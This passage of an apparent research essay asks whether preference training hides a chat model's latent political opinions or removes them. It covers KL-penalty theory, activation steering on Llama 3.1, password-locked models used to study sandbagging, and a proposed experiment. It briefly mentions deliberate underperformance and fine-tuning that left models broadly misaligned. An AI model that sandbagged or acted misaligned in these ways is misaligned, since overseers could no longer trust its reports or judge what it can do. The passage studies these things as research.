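The opposing answers have become rare, but their content is unchanged, and the two reasons still occur in a ratio of three to two. Further training could therefore restore the original balance without providing any arguments. It would only have to make all the opposing answers about 28 times as likely and the supporting ones about half as likely. If the demonstrations came equally from both sides, encoding which side each one took would require 2.9 bits on average under the narrowed model, compared with 1 bit under a balanced model. Closing that gap takes very little information, especially if one adjustment works for every question.

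A single adjustment across all issues may not be enough, because the side that raters disfavour may differ from issue to issue. For example, they might favour change on car-free streets but the status quo on school uniforms. Making the model less confident in general would raise the share of the rarer view on every issue, but not necessarily to the right level. To get the proportions right, the model would need some information about each issue.

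Training also preserves the content of a view only if all the answers expressing it earn equal rewards. If the argument about deliveries earned a scaled reward 1 higher than the argument about disabled access, its share of the opposing answers would rise from 60% to 80%. Strong enough training would leave only the best-rewarded version of each view.

The strength of the penalty also matters. A scaled gap of 4 could come from a reward gap of 0.4 with β at 10. With β at 100, the same reward gap would give a scaled gap of 40, and the opposing view's share would be about four in a billion billion. That share is above zero, as the formula always guarantees, but too small to show up in practice when sampling the model's answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that in common settings, such as a weak penalty, the ideal solution tends to concentrate on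 few answers, so even a perfectly trained model could be very narrow.

### Where real training departs from the theory

The formula doesn't cover the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage of post-training, which has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. SFT caused nearly all of the narrowing in the Think version of Olmo 3 7B.

The formula also assumes that training can set the probabilities for one prompt without affecting any other. Under that assumption, preference training on neutral questions could not change how a model responds when asked which of two answers expresses a given view. But Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided preference training with a weak penalty damaged recognition in GPT-4.1 mini. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the training also changed its behaviour on prompts outside the training data. Undoing this kind of change could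 take more information than the formula implies. The damage does not show that the model had lost the views, since a model narrowed by SFT regained recognition and steerability without seeing any new arguments.

Reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1 departed from the theory in another way. According to the formula, a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to where it started. But on Dierking and colleagues' free-text steering test, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.38 after training with the weakest penalty, and to 4.31 with a penalty a hundred times stronger. The size of the drop was more closely related to the length of training than to the strength of the penalty.

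These runs may exaggerate the problem, because the penalty applied only to how the model split probability between the two answer options in each question and did not constrain the rest of its behaviour. With the stronger penalty, the combined probability the model gave the two answer letters fell from more than 90% to 13%. In ordinary preference training, the penalty covers everything the model writes, so that training may do less damage of this kind.

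A model may also be unable to represent the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with toy models that choose each token based only on the previous one. Eight random starting models produced valid sequences 25% to 42% of the time. After training that rewarded validity, nearly all their output was valid, but it had almost no variety and was further from the ideal distribution than before. Other settings of the same models would have come much closer to it. Large language models are far more flexible, so this shows only that training can miss the ideal solution, perhaps by a lot.

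The theory therefore makes it plausible that preference training suppresses a model's views, but researchers have to examine a particular chat model to find out whether it still has the views it no longer expresses.

### Partisan content inside a chat model

Tam gave the same 84 prompts to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the chat version completes political sentences with balanced lists. The base model's scores along the direction in the activations that separates Republican from Democratic text covered a range of 1.75, compared with 0.40 for the chat model. The base model completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, by promoting free enterprise and limited government in the foundation's own voice. The chat model described the foundation and listed its positions.

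Tam concludes that post-training left the model's partisan knowledge in place but disconnected it from what the model writes. The best evidence that the knowledge remains is that a simple classifier can use the chat model's activations to predict the party of the member of Congress who wrote a tweet. Given one tweet from each party, it would correctly identify which was which about 94% of the time. The chat model evidently still represents differences between the parties, although telling their tweets apart requires less knowledge than arguing well for either one.

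The evidence for a cut connection comes from a second test, in which Tam identified directions in the activations that correspond to particular talking points and added them to both models as they generated text. Adding a direction associated with attacks on President Biden led the base model to call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat model still described them neutrally. This fits suppression, but it also suggests that the change is hard to reverse, since adding this direction failed to produce partisan text in the chat model even though adding the overall partisan direction had worked earlier.

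Tam did not fine-tune either model on partisan writing, so the study doesn't show how many demonstrations would restore the connection. It also covers only a single model.

### A lock keeps the good answers in training

Half of the examples used to lock a model pair the password with a good answer, so the model is still trained on the skill while it learns to hide it. But ordinary post-training does not deliberately preserve the views it makes less likely. If it damages those views without affecting the preferred answers, nothing in the training corrects the damage.

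The contrast is only partial, because a chat model's training data probably include some requests for persuasive essays, debate speeches and role-play. An instruction to argue for one side could therefore work a little like a password. How well such requests preserved a particular view would depend on whether they covered it.

Greenblatt and colleagues list three ways in which their models may differ from models whose capabilities are hidden for other reasons:

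- A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, while a naturally hidden capability may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. For opinions, the context might include the wording of the question, the apparent views of the user, and whether there is room for a long answer.
- A real model may never show the hidden behaviour by chance, which would leave reinforcement learning with nothing to reward. If a chat model gives the opposing view 1.8% of the time, 640 answers should include about twelve examples of it. At four in a billion billion, they would almost certainly include none.
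- Good answers may be less salient in a real model. A password-locked model has trained directly on good answers, so even without the password they may be relatively more likely than they would be in a natural case.

The exploration problem matters only for training from rewards. The other two differences also apply to fine-tuning on demonstrations, and salience is why Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about benign elicitation failures than about sandbagging.

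Nobody knows how much salience matters. Roger and Greenblatt briefly tried pretraining a code model so that various kinds of poor answer were more salient, and found very small effects. That is mildly reassuring, but their change did not reduce how much the model was trained to give good answers. They suggest building locks in which the model's activations with and without the password do not form two very different clusters, so that the password is one of many conditions the model learns in pretraining. Such a lock would be a better stand-in for a chat model that has drifted toward one view.

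Fine-tuning may also work better on chat models than on locked ones. Roger and Greenblatt point out that training a model to be useful in a few areas tends to make it useful in many others. If expressing a range of views is a similarly general habit, demonstrations on a few topics could restore it on every topic. That would be good evidence that the habit was latent, but weaker evidence that the model had accurate views on each topic.

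### No answer key for opinions

In experiments on locked skills, the target is the correct answer, and the model's score with the password is the upper limit. For opinions, researchers have to choose a target, because more variety is not always better and the right proportion of each opinion depends on which population the model should represent.

The same fine-tuning can succeed or fail depending on whether it is judged by how closely a model's answers match people's or by how varied they are, and both measures are reasonable. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) fine-tuned six language models on culture-specific data from the World Values Survey. All six came closer to the survey answers of real people, but their answers also became much less varied. On questions with separate categories, the fine-tuned models concentrated on one or two answers where people had given a broad range.

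Demonstrations of opinions may also teach the model the knowledge that the test is meant to reveal. A shopkeeper's argument that car-free streets prevent deliveries applies almost unchanged to parking charges and new bus lanes, whereas the solution to one algebra problem rarely includes the answer to another. A model that had never learned what shopkeepers think could therefore learn this argument from a single demonstration and do well on several related topics.

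Even if the demonstrations bring out views the model already had, they may favour views similar to the ones demonstrated. In one experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues gave some models two passwords, one for strong answers and another for answers of intermediate quality. When they fine-tuned these models on intermediate answers without a password, the models matched that level better and faster than ordinary locked models did. Already having a behaviour that fit the demonstrations seems to have made it easier to imitate them without releasing the strong answers. A chat model has presumably learned to write in many voices, so fine-tuning it on a few hundred people's answers could bring out voices like theirs and leave the others as rare as before.

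### An experiment that would fit the question

A direct test would apply the same small fine-tune to two matched models, one that certainly knows what various groups think and one that certainly doesn't, and compare the results. This is difficult with real opinions because nearly every large model has been trained on text about them, but researchers could invent the groups. For example, they could write 200 questions about local disputes, make up 40 communities, and randomly set the share of each community that chooses each answer. Because the shares are random, one community's answers provide no clue to another's, which makes a held-out recovery test informative.

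The researchers would then train three models.

| Model | What it learns about the communities | How it is narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Each community's real shares | Gives the real shares only with a password, and one standard view otherwise |
| Never learned | Shares reassigned to random communities on every pass | The same password and the same standard view |
| Narrowed | Each community's real shares | Preference training toward the standard view, with no password |

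The model that never learned the opinions would be trained on the same questions, answer format and overall mix of answers as the locked model, except that it would not learn which community holds which view. The narrowed model would test the disanalogy about salience, since nothing in its later training would preserve the real shares. Its score before narrowing would be its ceiling.

All three models would then train on the same 10, 50 or 250 answers, without the password. The answers would come from ten of the communities and half of the questions, and the test would cover the remaining communities and questions. The score would be the distance between a model's answers and each community's real shares. For comparison, the researchers would score random answers and the average of all the communities. As a control, they would repeat the fine-tuning with answers that all gave the standard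 view.

Suppose the locked model's distance from the real shares is 0.60 without the password and 0.10 with it. If fine-tuning lowers the distance to 0.20, it recovers 80% of the gap. But suppose the same fine-tuning also takes the model that never learned the opinions from 0.60 to 0.40. That closes 40% of the gap with no relevant knowledge, perhaps by spreading out the model's answers. Only the other half of the locked model's gain would then be evidence of stored opinions.

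The main possible results would have different implications for chat models.

| Locked model | Model that never learned the opinions | What this would show |
|---|---|---|
| Improves greatly on new communities and questions | Hardly improves | A small fine-tune can release stored opinions, so a similar gain in a chat model would be good evidence of suppression |
| Improves greatly on new communities and questions | Improves just as much | The gain comes from something the demonstrations teach, such as spreading answers out |
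| Improves only on communities in the demonstrations | Does the same | The demonstrations supply the opinions |
| Hardly improves at all | Hardly improves at all | Stored opinions can stay hidden after a small fine-tune, so a failure in a chat model would not show that it lacked them |

Comparing the narrowed model with the locked one would show how far a favourable result applies beyond passwords. If both recovered after about the same number of demonstrations, experiments on locked models would be a fair guide to how easily suppressed opinions come back. If the locked model needed ten demonstrations and the narrowed one needed thousands, those experiments would make suppressed opinions seem much easier to recover than they are.

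One drawback of invented opinions is that a model would learn them in fine-tuning, essentially as a table of numbers. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned this way are stored superficially. Real opinions are more deeply connected to everything else a model has read. To test real opinions, researchers could pretrain two small models, one of them without any text about certain groups, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with hazardous biology. The demonstrations would then have to come from unrelated groups and topics, because real opinions are correlated. The tests with invented and real opinions have opposite weaknesses, so agreement between their results would be fairly convincing.

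### Studies that cover part of the design

Dierking and colleagues' repair experiments come close to testing the narrowed model, but they lack a comparison model that never learned the opposing view.

In *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025) used 50 annotated examples to steer language models. This brought the models' answers closer to human answers on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions about global issues. But without a model known to have or lack the opinions beforehand, the result doesn't show whether the examples elicited opinions the models already had or taught them new ones.

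The test on unrelated groups has a close parallel in privacy research. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) studied whether fine-tuning revives associations with particular people that a model has memorised but no longer readily produces. In one control, the training examples concerned only people who were absent from both the memorised data and the test. The share of hidden associations the models produced still rose from 42% to 57% in GPT-2 Medium and from 55% to 69% in GPT-2 Large, although none of the exact test answers appeared in the training examples. The gain disappeared when one generic question replaced the questions about particular people, so an opinion experiment that used groups in place of people should probably name a group in every demonstration. It would still need the model that never learned the opinions, to rule out that the training merely improves guessing.

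*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models with different pretraining, although it concerns dispositions rather than opinions. The models include one with filtered pretraining data and one whose data contained extra material about well-behaved AI. After each was fine-tuned on three narrow sets of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, all four became broadly misaligned. Their answers were about equally extreme, even those of the models that had behaved best beforehand.

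If an experiment on opinions turned out this way, the model that never learned the opinions would have improved as much as the locked one, so the fine-tune would not be evidence of anything latent. But the filtered model may still have learned something relevant in pretraining. If the filter removed only text about AI, the remaining data would still have included a lot about greedy and dishonest people, which the model could have drawn on. Similarly, a model pretrained without any text about shopkeepers could infer many of their opinions from text about restaurant owners and delivery drivers.
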